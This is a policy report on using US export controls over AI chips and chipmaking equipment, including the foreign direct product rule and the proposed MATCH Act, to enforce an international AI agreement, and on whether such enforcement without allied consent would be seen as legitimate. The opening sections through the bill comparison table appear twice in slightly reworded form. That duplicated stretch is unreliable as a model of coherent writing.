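# The legitimacy of an AI agreement enforced through US control of the chip supply chain

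## How US chip rules reach foreign companies and could stand in for allied consent

An international agreement to limit dangerous AI would need a way to deal with states that refuse to join or that join and then cheat. One proposal is to cut those states off from advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. A few companies in the United States and allied countries supply nearly all of these goods, and the US government claims authority over many of them even when one foreign company makes them abroad and sells them to another. The US government could therefore try to enforce the agreement even without its allies' consent. This might look so much like American rule that China and developing countries would stay out, but states might ignore an agreement with weaker enforcement.

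### Why chips, and who supplies them

AI models are hard to control directly because anyone who has a trained model's file can copy it. Chips are easier to control because they are physical goods made in a small number of factories. Developers train and run the most capable models on very large numbers of specialised chips, and a state that cannot buy them has no easy substitute. *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece in America's AI Export Control Strategy* (2026), a Foundation for American Innovation paper that argues for tighter controls, puts the US share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 75 percent and China's at 15 percent.

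Denying chips mostly affects future supply, since chips already delivered keep working. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, note that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on Nvidia H800 chips, which US rules did not restrict until October 2023.

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain controlled by so few firms or states that closing it stops everyone downstream. The AI chip supply chain has several chokepoints, in different countries. American companies, Nvidia above all, design the processors and write most of the software that chip designers use. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures Nvidia's processors. TSMC relies on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that the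 most advanced chips require. The processors also need high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor), which comes mainly from South Korea. Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron make tools for etching silicon and depositing thin films on it, and Japan also supplies many of the specialty chemicals. The United States has large toolmakers too, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

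No country can cut off access to the chip supply chain by controlling only the goods on its own soil. When the United States introduced its first broad chip controls on China in October 2022, an American official told Reuters that unilateral controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". Washington can either persuade the other supplier countries to adopt similar controls or apply American law to their companies.

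### What US export law covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the chip export controls. Its Export Administration Regulations list goods, software and technology that need a licence for some destinations. BIS generally presumes it will refuse licences for AI chips bound for China, so, as Allen and Goldston point out, the licence requirement works as a ban.

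BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names companies and other organisations whose activities the US government considers contrary to its security or foreign policy. Anyone who wants to send them goods covered by the regulations needs a licence, often even for goods that would otherwise not require one. The list includes Huawei, the memory maker YMTC and the toolmaker Naura. Other rules restrict goods according to how the buyer will use them, and since October 2022 the restricted uses have included producing advanced chips in China. US citizens and companies also need a licence to help with that production, even when every item involved is foreign.

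Apart from the rule on people, these controls apply only to items that are "subject to" the regulations. These include goods inside the United States and US-made goods abroad. Products that a foreign company makes outside the United States are harder to classify, and the regulations use two tests for them. *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law* (Voetelink, 2023) describes both tests in detail.

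Under the de minimis test, a whole product falls under US rules if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of it, usually 10 or 25 percent depending on the destination. For some sensitive content, the threshold is zero.

The foreign direct product rule can cover a foreign company's product because of how it was made, even if the product contains no American parts and never enters US territory. The rule can apply if the maker used certain US technology or software, or if the plant or a major piece of its equipment is itself a product of such technology. Voetelink, who teaches law at the Netherlands Defence Academy, calls this connection "the thinnest nexus with the US imaginable". It is actually several rules, each with its own conditions on the type of product and on the destination or buyer.

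The rule dates from 1959 and for most of its history covered security-sensitive goods. In 2020 BIS applied it to a single company, Huawei, and to less sensitive items. In 2022 BIS applied it to whole countries for the first time, Russia and Belarus, and later that year to chips for advanced computing in China. The largest expansion came in December 2024, when BIS extended US controls to foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any amount of US-origin chips, and counted any chip made with American machines as US-origin. Allen and Goldston conclude that this covers effectively every chip in the world. Since it is hard to build a modern machine without chips, US jurisdiction over chipmaking equipment is now limited in practice mostly by the exemptions Washington chooses to give.

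Lawyers call this reach extraterritorial. Here, extraterritorial enforcement means applying one state's law to what foreign companies do outside that state's borders.

### One machine on its way to China

Suppose ASML sells a deep-ultraviolet immersion machine to a Chinese factory that makes advanced processors. The technology is older than extreme ultraviolet, but it can still be used to make advanced chips. ASML assembles the machine in the Netherlands and ships it directly to China.

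Dutch law applies first. In June 2023 the Dutch government issued a regulation that requires an export licence for advanced chipmaking equipment, using a power that EU law leaves to member states for reasons of public security. If the government refuses a licence, the sale can't go ahead, so US law matters only if the government grants one.

ASML's lawyers then have to check the American rules. The machine is not of US origin. If controlled American parts made up a hypothetical 15 percent of its value, it would fall below the ordinary 25 percent de minimis threshold for US jurisdiction. But its control electronics contain many chips, almost certainly made with American equipment, so under the December 2024 approach the machine can still come within US jurisdiction. The customer and the purpose then matter, because the Chinese company may be on the Entity List and the factory makes advanced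 chips.

US regulations currently exempt some equipment from certain allied supplier countries, and Washington has given the Netherlands and Japan time to bring their own controls into line. Because of this exemption, the decision on this machine rests largely with Dutch officials for now. In December 2024, by contrast, BIS applied the expanded rule to South Korean chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, even when shipped from Korea, and offered Seoul an exemption if it adopted equivalent controls.

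Chipmaking machines also need servicing after delivery. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese factories to calibrate tools and swap parts, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. American toolmakers are barred from doing this work at advanced Chinese factories, but their Dutch and Japanese competitors are not. Restricting service is useful for enforcement because it affects machines a state already has. Some experts ChinaTalk cites think unserviced tools would stop working within a year. ChinaTalk itself doubts that the factories would halt, since most of the engineers are Chinese and could do the same work for another employer.

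### The MATCH Act: a deadline, then American jurisdiction

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, is a bill now before Congress that would turn the treatment of South Korea into a general procedure. It concerns export controls on China and a few other states. It is not an AI agreement, because it places no limits on AI development, in the United States or elsewhere, and other states cannot join it. This report uses it as an example because its text shows how American jurisdiction could replace an ally's decision.

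In the version that members introduced on 2 April 2026, the procedure runs like this:

- On enactment, US officials begin talks with every "allied supplier country", meaning a country that makes the equipment in question and is not itself a target. They ask it to stop selling that equipment to the target countries, and to refuse licences for supplying or servicing listed facilities.
- By day 60 the officials give Congress a list of the equipment and the facilities. By day 90 they report which allies have not acted and what incentives might help.
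- By day 150 they either certify that all the allies have put the controls in place or name those that have not. They may extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" and the delay serves US national security.
- Without the certification, they must issue regulations that "establish U.S. jurisdiction" over the equipment coming from the countries on the list. They can do so directly, or by restricting essential components that US rules already cover.
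- Once an ally has put all the controls in place, they may lift the American ones for goods from that country.

For the Dutch machine this would remove most of the doubt. The bill sets the de minimis threshold at zero, and it covers all deep-ultraviolet immersion machines whatever their performance. If The Hague had not acted when the deadline passed, BIS would have to apply a policy of denial to the sale and to any later servicing. (There is an exception for existing factories in the target countries that foreign companies own and run.)

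The release clause is weaker than it first appears, because officials "may" end the American controls once an ally has acted but don't have to. If the ally later weakens its own controls, they "shall" restore the American ones within 60 days of finding that it has done so. Release is also available only to allies. The bill names China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia as targets but includes no way for them to get off the list. An AI agreement would need one, since the pressure would be meant to change the target's behavior.

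The bill's text has changed since April. Its sponsor, Representative Michael Baumgartner, offered a substitute, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), for a committee session on 22 April, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill. The U.S. Senate has its own version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026).

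| | House bill as introduced | Committee substitute | Senate bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| One possible extension | up to 90 days | up to 60 days | up to 90 days |
| What brings in US jurisdiction | No certification that all allies have acted | No certification that all allies have acted | A certification, for each country, that diplomacy has failed |
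| Policy on export licences | Denial | Presumption of denial | Denial |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years | None |

I think the House and Senate bills differ in substance on consent in only one way, but it is an important one. ChinaTalk regards the bills as identical in substance and different mainly in tone.

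## How US chip rules reach foreign companies and could stand in for allied consent

An international agreement to limit dangerous AI would need a way to deal with states that refuse to join or that join and cheat. One proposal is to cut those states off from advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. A few companies in the United States and allied countries supply nearly all of these goods, and the US government claims authority over many of the goods even when one foreign company makes them abroad and sells them to another. The United States could therefore try to enforce the agreement without its allies' consent. Enforcement by the US alone might look so much like American rule that China and developing countries would stay out, but states might ignore an agreement with weaker enforcement.

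### Why chips, and who supplies them

AI models are hard to control directly because a trained model is a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Chips are easier to control because they are physical goods made in a small number of factories. Developers train and run the most capable models on very large numbers of specialised chips, so a state that cannot buy them has no easy substitute. In *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece in America's AI Export Control Strategy* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that wants tighter controls, puts the US share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 75 percent and China's at 15 percent.

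Denying chips mostly affects future supply, since chips already delivered keep working. In *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, Allen and Goldston (2025) note that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on Nvidia H800 chips, which US rules did not restrict until October 2023.

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain controlled by so few firms or states that closing it stops everyone downstream. The supply chain for AI chips has several, in different countries. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the processors, and American companies also write most of the software that chip designers use. Nvidia relies mainly on TSMC, in Taiwan, to manufacture its processors. TSMC relies on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet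 machines that the most advanced chips require. The processors also need high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor), which comes mainly from South Korea. Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron make tools for etching silicon and depositing thin films on it, and Japan also supplies many of the specialty chemicals. The United States has large toolmakers too, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

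No country can block access to the chip supply chain by controlling only the goods on its own soil. When the United States introduced its first broad chip controls on China in October 2022, an American official told Reuters that unilateral controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". Washington can either persuade the other supplier countries to adopt similar controls or apply American law to their companies.

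### What US export law covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs US export controls on chips. Its Export Administration Regulations list goods, software and technology that need a licence for some destinations. BIS generally presumes it will refuse licences for controlled chips bound for China, so the licence requirement works as a ban, as Allen and Goldston point out.

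BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names companies and other organisations whose activities the US government considers contrary to its security or foreign policy. Anyone sending them goods covered by the regulations needs a licence, often even for goods that would not otherwise require one. Huawei, the memory maker YMTC and the toolmaker Naura are on the list. Other rules apply based on how the buyer will use the goods, and since October 2022 these have covered the production of advanced chips in China. Under a further rule, US citizens and companies need a licence to help with that production even when every item involved is foreign.

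Apart from the rule on people, these controls apply only to items "subject to" the regulations. Goods inside the United States are subject to them, as are US-made goods abroad. Products that a foreign company makes outside the United States are harder cases, for which the regulations use two tests. *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law* (Voetelink, 2023) sets out both tests in detail.

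Under the de minimis test, US rules cover a whole product if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of it, usually 10 or 25 percent depending on the destination. For some sensitive content, the threshold is zero.

The foreign direct product rule concerns how a product was made. It can cover a product that contains no American parts and never enters US territory, if the maker used certain US technology or software, or if the plant or a major piece of its equipment is itself a product of such technology. Voetelink, who teaches law at the Netherlands Defence Academy, describes this link as "the thinnest nexus with the US imaginable". The rule is a family of rules, each with its own conditions about the type of product and about the destination or the buyer.

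The foreign direct product rule dates from 1959, and for most of its history it covered security-sensitive goods. In 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied it to a single company, Huawei, and to less sensitive items. In 2022 BIS applied it to whole countries for the first time, Russia and Belarus, and later that year to chips for advanced computing in China. The largest step came in December 2024, when BIS extended US controls to foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any US-origin chips, and counted any chip made with American machines as US-origin. Allen and Goldston conclude that this covers effectively every chip on earth. Since modern machines are hard to build without chips, US jurisdiction over chipmaking equipment is now limited in practice mostly by the exemptions Washington decides to give.

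Extraterritorial enforcement is the general name for this: applying one state's law to the conduct of foreign companies outside its borders.

### One machine on its way to China

Suppose ASML sells a deep-ultraviolet immersion machine to a Chinese factory that makes advanced processors. This is an older type than extreme-ultraviolet machines, but a factory can still make advanced chips with it. ASML assembles the machine in the Netherlands and ships it directly to China.

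Dutch law applies first. In June 2023 the Dutch government issued a regulation that requires an export licence for advanced chipmaking equipment, using a power that EU law leaves to member states for reasons of public security. If Dutch officials refuse the licence, the sale cannot go ahead, so US law matters only if they grant it.

ASML's lawyers then have to check the American rules. The machine is not of US origin, and if controlled American parts made up 15 percent of its value (an invented figure), it would fall below the ordinary 25 percent de minimis threshold. But under the December 2024 approach, the machine can still come under US jurisdiction, because its control electronics contain many chips that were almost certainly made with American equipment. The customer and the purpose then matter, because the Chinese company may be on the Entity List and the factory makes advanced chips.

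US regulations currently exempt some equipment from certain allied supplier countries, and Washington has given the Netherlands and Japan time to bring their own controls into line. For now, the decision on this machine rests largely with Dutch officials. In December 2024, by contrast, BIS applied the expanded rule to South Korean chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, even when the seller ships from Korea, but left open an exemption if Seoul adopted equivalent controls.

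Chipmaking tools also need servicing after delivery. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese factories to calibrate tools and replace parts, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a newsletter analysis. American toolmakers are barred from doing this work at advanced Chinese factories, but their Dutch and Japanese competitors are still allowed to. Restricting servicing could help enforce an agreement because it would affect machines that a state already has. Some experts think unserviced tools would stop working within a year. ChinaTalk doubts that the factories would shut down, since most of the service engineers are Chinese and could keep doing the work for another employer.

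### The MATCH Act: a deadline, then American jurisdiction

A bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would turn the treatment of South Korea into a general procedure. The bill concerns export controls on China and a few other states. It is not an AI agreement, since it limits no one's AI development, including that of the United States, and creates nothing for other states to join. But its text shows how American jurisdiction could take the place of an ally's decision.

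In the version that members introduced on 2 April 2026, the procedure runs like this:

- On enactment, US officials begin talks with every "allied supplier country", meaning a country that makes the equipment in question and is not itself a target. They ask it to stop selling that equipment to the target countries, and to refuse licences for supplying or servicing certain facilities there.
- By day 60 the officials give Congress a list of the equipment and the facilities. By day 90 they report which allies have not acted and what incentives might help.
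- By day 150 they either certify that all the allies have put the controls in place or name those that have not. They may extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" and the delay serves US national security.
- Without the certification, they must issue regulations that "establish U.S. jurisdiction" over the equipment coming from the countries they have named. They can do so directly, or by restricting essential components that US rules already cover.
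- Once an ally has put all the controls in place, they may lift the American ones for goods from that country.

For the Dutch machine this would remove most of the doubt. The bill sets the de minimis threshold at zero, and it covers all deep-ultraviolet immersion machines whatever their performance. If the Dutch government had not acted when the deadline passed, BIS would have to apply a policy of denial to the sale and to any later servicing. (There is an exception for existing factories in the target countries that foreign companies own and run.)

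Under the release clause, officials "may" end the American controls once an ally has acted, but they don't have to. If the ally later weakens its own controls, officials "shall" restore the American ones within 60 days of finding that it has done so. The offer also goes only to allies. The bill names China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia as targets but doesn't specify what any of them could do to get off the list. An AI agreement would need to specify this, since the purpose of the pressure would be to change what the target does.

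Representative Michael Baumgartner, the bill's sponsor, offered a rewritten version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), for the House Foreign Affairs Committee's session on 22 April. The committee advanced the bill that day. The Senate has its own version, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026).

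| | House bill as introduced | Committee substitute | Senate bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| One possible extension | up to 90 days | up to 60 days | up to 90 days |
| What brings in US jurisdiction | No certification that all allies have acted | No certification that all allies have acted | A certification, country by country, that diplomacy has failed |
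| Policy on export licences | Denial | Presumption of denial | Denial |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years | None |

The House and Senate bills seem to differ in substance on allied consent, although ChinaTalk regards them as identical in substance and different mainly in tone. The House text extends US jurisdiction by default if officials cannot certify that every ally has acted. Under the Senate text, officials must first certify, for the particular country, that they have exhausted diplomatic channels without success and that more delay would materially undermine US national security. An administration that did not want a confrontation with the Netherlands could probably decline to make that certification.

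In June, Baumgartner offered another version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). It keeps the 240-day and 60-day periods, requires officials to consult allies when identifying chokepoints, and lets officials keep their certifications to Congress confidential. The MATCH Act was not law in early December 2026, and a senator has suggested it may be delayed until 2027 (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026).

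### What an ally's consent adds

Congress could attach the same procedure to an AI agreement. Supplier states would have a fixed period to ratify the agreement or pass matching export rules, and BIS would apply American rules to the companies of any state that did neither.

Allied consent means an allied government's own decision to join an agreement or impose its controls, by ratification or by national law. If the Netherlands ratified an AI agreement, the Dutch parliament would approve it, and Dutch law would give Dutch officials the power to stop the machine. ASML could challenge them in a Dutch court, and Dutch voters could elect a parliament that wanted to withdraw. If US rules stand in for that consent, the official who stops the machine works in Washington, under a statute that Dutch voters had no say in. Under the committee substitute, for example, an Under Secretary of Commerce would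 write to the chief executives of foreign equipment makers, setting out their obligations under US rules and the penalties for breaking them.

A government can consent without a treaty. The Netherlands did so through its 2023 regulation, and Japan did so that year by requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment under a 1949 statute. Both governments acted after a reported deal with Washington, but each used its own law and officials.

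That route was slower and left gaps. The two governments announced their plans in March 2023, but Japan didn't begin enforcement until July, and the Netherlands until September. Chinese companies used the time to stockpile equipment. According to a *Financial Times* analysis that Allen and Goldston cite, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. Neither country copied the Entity List or the American rule on helping with advanced production. Companies can also avoid national controls by moving production abroad. When Japan restricted exports of certain chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Japanese firms moved production to their subsidiaries there, which was legal because Japan has no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule.

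A lack of legal powers only partly explains why allies fall short, though. Allen and Goldston find that the main supplier countries can generally add chips and chipmaking tools to their national control lists if they want to. An ally that leaves a tool off its list has often chosen to do so, and American jurisdiction would override that choice.

Suppose the Dutch parliament passes the controls on day 149 because it would rather have Dutch rules than American ones. This counts as consent by the definition above, since Dutch officials would enforce Dutch law and a later parliament could repeal it. But people in the Netherlands and elsewhere may not give that consent much weight, because it was given under threat.

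### Legitimacy, legality and effectiveness

Perceived legitimacy is the belief of states or publics that an institution has the right to make and enforce its rules. An institution has justified legitimacy if it actually has that right by moral or legal standards, whatever people believe. Either kind can exist without the other. For example, a government could persuade most of the world to accept an unfair arrangement. A fair arrangement could also lack perceived legitimacy because it comes from a state that nobody trusts.

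Perceived legitimacy can be observed in what governments say, what they sign and what they do when they could get away with cheating. People who agree on all the facts may still disagree about justified legitimacy, including whether the consent of supplier states is enough or the states that stand to lose their chips should also have a say.

Legality is separate from legitimacy, although legal standards can inform a judgement of justified legitimacy. Lawyers ask whether a state has jurisdiction over the foreign conduct it regulates, and a rule may pass that test even if the affected states resent it. Voetelink argues that US security concerns can in principle justify the foreign direct product rules under international law, but he also advises Washington to give better reasons for its decisions so that affected states will accept them more readily.

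An export control is effective if it keeps ASML's machines out of Chinese factories. ASML might comply with an American order that the Dutch government considered unlawful and most Dutch people considered an insult, because it could not build its machines without American components. So compliance on its own is poor evidence that people consider an order legitimate.

Allied consent would also leave some objections unanswered. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all adopted an agreement's export rules through their own laws, American officials would no longer be giving orders to companies there. But a developing country that buys chips and makes none could still object that a few rich suppliers had written the rules without it.

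## The case that coercion would make the agreement look like American rule

A developing country that buys all its chips would have a further objection if the United States enforced the agreement alone, because one supplier, acting under its own law, would decide who gets cut off. The argument against such enforcement is that governments accept burdensome rules more readily when they helped make them, and enforcement under one state's domestic law denies them that role. Other governments would then conclude that the rules serve the enforcer, especially if it already uses the same tools against a rival. Some would refuse to join, others would join but enforce the rules half-heartedly, and nearly all would look for ways to do without American technology.

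### Why a part in making the rules matters

Governments can have quite different reasons for obeying the same rule. Hurd, in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), names three: coercion, when a state fears punishment; self-interest, when obeying pays; and legitimacy, when the state believes the rule ought to be obeyed. (He means perceived legitimacy.)

Malaysian customs officers might stop a crate of AI chips on its way to a country under sanction because Malaysia fears American penalties, because it wants to protect its own supply of chips, or because it regards the rule as binding. The crate stays in port in all three cases, but the motives lead to different behavior later. In Hurd's account, a coerced government complies poorly when nobody is watching, so the enforcer has to spend heavily on surveillance. A self-interested government keeps reassessing its options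 and leaves once another serves it better. A government that accepts the rule as legitimate complies out of habit. Hurd thinks legitimacy requires more of an enforcer than coercion does in the short run but has advantages in the long run.

A rule can seem legitimate because of its content, the procedure that produced it or who issued it, so a government might come to accept a sensible chip limit that American officials wrote. Hurd also grants that many relations people now accept as legitimate, perhaps including all modern liberal democracies, began as coercion. The claim about taking part therefore describes a tendency, which Hurd supports with political theory and the norms of sovereignty but doesn't test.

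*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) helps explain why procedure matters. Someone who has agreed to follow a club's rules has a reason to follow a particular rule even if they don't think it is a good one. An AI agreement would probably produce many disputed rules, since officials would have to keep revising which chips count as dangerous. A government that had agreed to the procedure for revising the rules could accept a revision it disliked. Without that agreement, it would weigh each revision on its merits and on the penalty for ignoring it.

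### What enforcement under US law takes away

Even if many states wrote the rules together, the United States would have a lot of discretion in enforcing them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security decides which companies go on the Entity List, which allies get exemptions and which licence applications succeed, and the other states that negotiated the agreement would have no say in those decisions.

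One legal argument is that such coercion is a form of foreign rule. Two UN human rights covenants recognise the right of all peoples to self-determination. On this argument, that right includes a people's choice of its own laws, so other states may not legislate for it uninvited, even if their purpose is benevolent or their enforcement is lax. But a state may still regulate its own nationals abroad and apply rules that the other people has accepted through a treaty or customary international law.

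An American court convicted the British preacher Abu Hamza in 2014 over a hostage-taking in Yemen in 1998. Britain, Yemen and the United States had all joined the international convention against hostage-taking, so prosecuting him for it enforced a rule that all three had accepted. But he was also charged under the American ban on "material support" for terrorism, which goes well beyond that convention and could cover giving a lift to a relative who belongs to a terrorist group. On this argument, the ban is foreign rule where it goes further than other peoples have agreed to.

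The same distinction would apply to an AI agreement. If the Netherlands ratified the agreement, American penalties on ASML for breaking its terms would enforce a Dutch commitment. They would not if the Netherlands had refused to join, or if BIS enforced stricter rules than the agreement contained. US enforcement is therefore hardest to defend when a supplier country has not consented, which is the situation the MATCH Act procedure is designed for.

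Most international lawyers accept that states have wider powers than this. A more practical answer is that nobody forces ASML to use American technology, and a company that buys it accepts American terms. But those terms can change after the purchase, so a company that equipped its factory years ago may face new limits on whom it can sell to. The answer works better if Washington stops exporting American components, since that is a decision about its own goods. The House version of the MATCH Act allows this. It would give the pressure a firmer legal basis, but a Dutch government facing the loss of those components would probably resent it just as much.

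### The legal dispute over the foreign direct product rule

International law generally lets a state regulate conduct abroad only if it has a genuine connection to that conduct. Voetelink rejects the idea that a foreign machine counts as American because of the technology used to make it, since objects don't have a nationality the way people and companies do. He relies instead on the protective principle, which lets a state regulate foreigners' acts abroad when they threaten its vital interests. The usual examples are espionage and counterfeiting the state's currency.

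Voetelink finds that this principle easily covers the older rules on sensitive military and dual-use technology. The 2022 rules on China are harder to fit, because developing AI with advanced chips is "a far cry" from counterfeiting. He thinks the principle might still cover them, since AI may bring new dangers and China has a policy of turning civilian technology to military use. But he asks Washington for better reasons and warns against taking other governments' silence as acceptance.

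Teter's *Out of Control* (2026), written after the controls had expanded for three more years, is more critical. Teter has few objections to rules that name particular dangerous items, such as advanced chips, and mainly criticizes the rules tied to the Entity List. On Teter's reading, these can cover almost any product made with certain American technology, even a French robot vacuum cleaner, if the buyer is a listed company.

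The American case against Seagate, a disk-drive maker incorporated in Ireland, shows how indirect the link between a product and US jurisdiction can be. Seagate used machines in Singapore to coat the surfaces of drives, which it then sold to Huawei. It had needed no American licence to send the machines there, and the drives were not on any list of sensitive goods. But the machines were products of controlled American technology, so US rules covered the drives once Huawei was the buyer. Seagate settled in 2023 for about $300 million.

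Teter also points to the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. The rule would have added tens of thousands of companies to those already restricted. That November, BIS suspended it for a year as part of a deal in which China agreed to halt export restrictions on rare earth metals. In 2019, a World Trade Organization panel had held in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that states must invoke national security in good faith and may not relabel trade interests as security interests. Teter takes the deal as strong evidence of bad faith and concludes that the Entity List rules likely violate international law or soon will. That inference is open to doubt, because rare earths also have military uses and a government might reasonably trade one security measure for another.

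Challengers can also turn to American law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 calls for limiting unilateral controls to the protection of specific security and foreign policy interests. Teter argues that courts should read the act in line with international law, but does not expect many challengers to win. American judges tend to defer to the government on national security, and a federal appeals court read the act broadly in 2022. Foreign governments have even less recourse. The United States no longer accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and it has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, so a state that loses a WTO case can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing.

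Controls on advanced chips under an AI agreement would have a better legal basis than most of what Teter attacks, because they would apply to a specific item and rest on a stated danger. They would lose some of that advantage if BIS extended them to ordinary goods or traded them away in a tariff dispute. No court is likely to settle the matter, so other governments will decide for themselves what the controls are for.

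### Whose interests the rules appear to serve

American officials have said openly that the chip controls are meant to keep the United States ahead of China. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the aim was to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in computing technologies. The controls also have a commercial side. The foreign direct product rule covers TSMC and Samsung, so they can't pick up the sales that American companies have to give up, and this makes the American companies less likely to lobby against the rule.

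If BIS then used the same rule and the same list for an AI agreement, a foreign government would struggle to tell a refusal on safety grounds from one meant to preserve the American lead. A freeze on new capacity could add to the suspicion, because the United States already has most of the world's AI computing power and a freeze would also preserve its lead.

China already describes US chip controls as coercion. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. The Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Long-arm jurisdiction is Beijing's usual name for extraterritorial enforcement. Guo accused the United States of overstretching the idea of national security,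 interfering in normal trade, harming Chinese companies' legitimate rights and disrupting supply chains, and said the rule went against understandings between the two governments.

People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet, makes the complaint on the allies' behalf too. It accuses Washington of using domestic law to dictate the policies of sovereign states, and quotes the EU trade commissioner as saying that controls between allies must be "agreed, not imposed".

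China's own record weakens Guo's objection as a statement of principle. The national security law it adopted for Hong Kong in 2020 applies to foreigners abroad, and one of the first people charged was Samuel Chu, an American citizen who ran an advocacy group in Washington. The regulations China issued in April 2026 to counter foreign extraterritorial measures also target only "unlawful" ones. Still, other governments can find the objection convincing without thinking that China lives up to it. Guo was talking about trade controls. The statement suggests how Beijing would describe an AI agreement that relied on them, but it doesn't settle whether China would refuse to join.

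Developing countries have a related complaint, that the states with an advanced technology decide who else may have it, give security as the reason and keep the economic gains. Export controls already work partly this way. Groups of supplier states, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement (which covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods), draw up lists of sensitive items, and states outside the groups regularly adopt them, as Voetelink notes. Western rules on other subjects have met similar criticism, for example that the EU's data protection law keeps Africans from taking full part in the digital economy. The complaint has some force for AI chips because the same processors that could train a dangerous model also run ordinary medical and business software. A country that has never had advanced AI would be accepting limits on it under rules run by the United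 States, which has the most.

### How the damage would spread

Target states might refuse to join. In Hurd's account, coercion tends to produce resentment along with compliance, and each use of it makes the target less likely to comply voluntarily the next time. A government that might have accepted limits on AI for its own safety would have to convince its public that it was not giving in to Washington. This would be particularly difficult for China, which has spent years calling American chip controls illegitimate and would be joining an agreement that depended on them. But when a state refuses in the name of sovereignty, that is weak evidence by itself of its real motive, since a free rider that wanted to benefit from other states' restraint without restraining itself would give the same reason.

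Allies might enforce the rules half-heartedly. Open defiance is less likely, because the United States can punish large companies that do business there, as Seagate found. But smugglers move chips through shell companies and false paperwork, and catching them depends on customs and licensing officials who follow up when something looks odd. Hurd considers coercion badly suited to work that needs initiative or enthusiasm. Dutch officials who resented an American order could do only what it required. Teter adds that some foreign companies may already have all the American equipment they need and own nothing that US authorities could seize. Washington would struggle to enforce a penalty against them unless local authorities accepted the rule.

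The third kind of damage involves companies and states that have broken no rules. Teter expects foreign businesses to move away from American technology, because anyone who builds a factory with it risks a sudden new limit on where they can sell. Teter infers this from incentives and gives no figures on companies that have switched.

Any credible threat to cut off chips gives its target a reason to look for substitutes, even if many states make the threat together. But more states would feel exposed if the United States enforced the agreement alone. A buyer that followed the rules would have little to fear if the agreement defined violations in advance and several states judged them. If Washington decided alone, Brazil or India might prepare for a cut-off over an unrelated dispute. The substitutes they funded would then also be available to states that had cheated.

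### Hard bargaining and imposition

One reply is that powerful states have pressed weaker ones into most treaties, and many of those treaties work. If pressure alone made an agreement illegitimate, very few would be legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane concede that joining the WTO is hardly voluntary for a weak democracy, given how much it would lose by staying out. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids a treaty obtained by the unlawful threat or use of force, but has no such rule for economic pressure.

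Hurd distinguishes coercion, which leaves the weaker party worse off than it was before, from a self-interested deal, which leaves that party better off than any other option it has, even if someone else has removed some of its options. By this test, offering chips in return for inspections to a country that could not previously buy them is a deal, while threatening to cut off chips that a country already buys from Taiwan is coercion. The two sides may disagree about the starting point for this comparison, though. Washington can say that nobody is entitled to American technology, and the buyer can say that its contract is with a Taiwanese company. Washington's position is more convincing for goods made in America than for a sale between two foreign firms.

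In a hard bargain, the weaker side can usually get some of the text changed, and it can hold the stronger side to its promises. Under the MATCH Act procedure, by contrast, American officials set the terms and the United States promises nothing about its own AI development. An agreement that also restrained American developers, and let someone other than the US government judge violations, would be much closer to a bargain, even if some states joined the negotiations because they feared losing access to chips.

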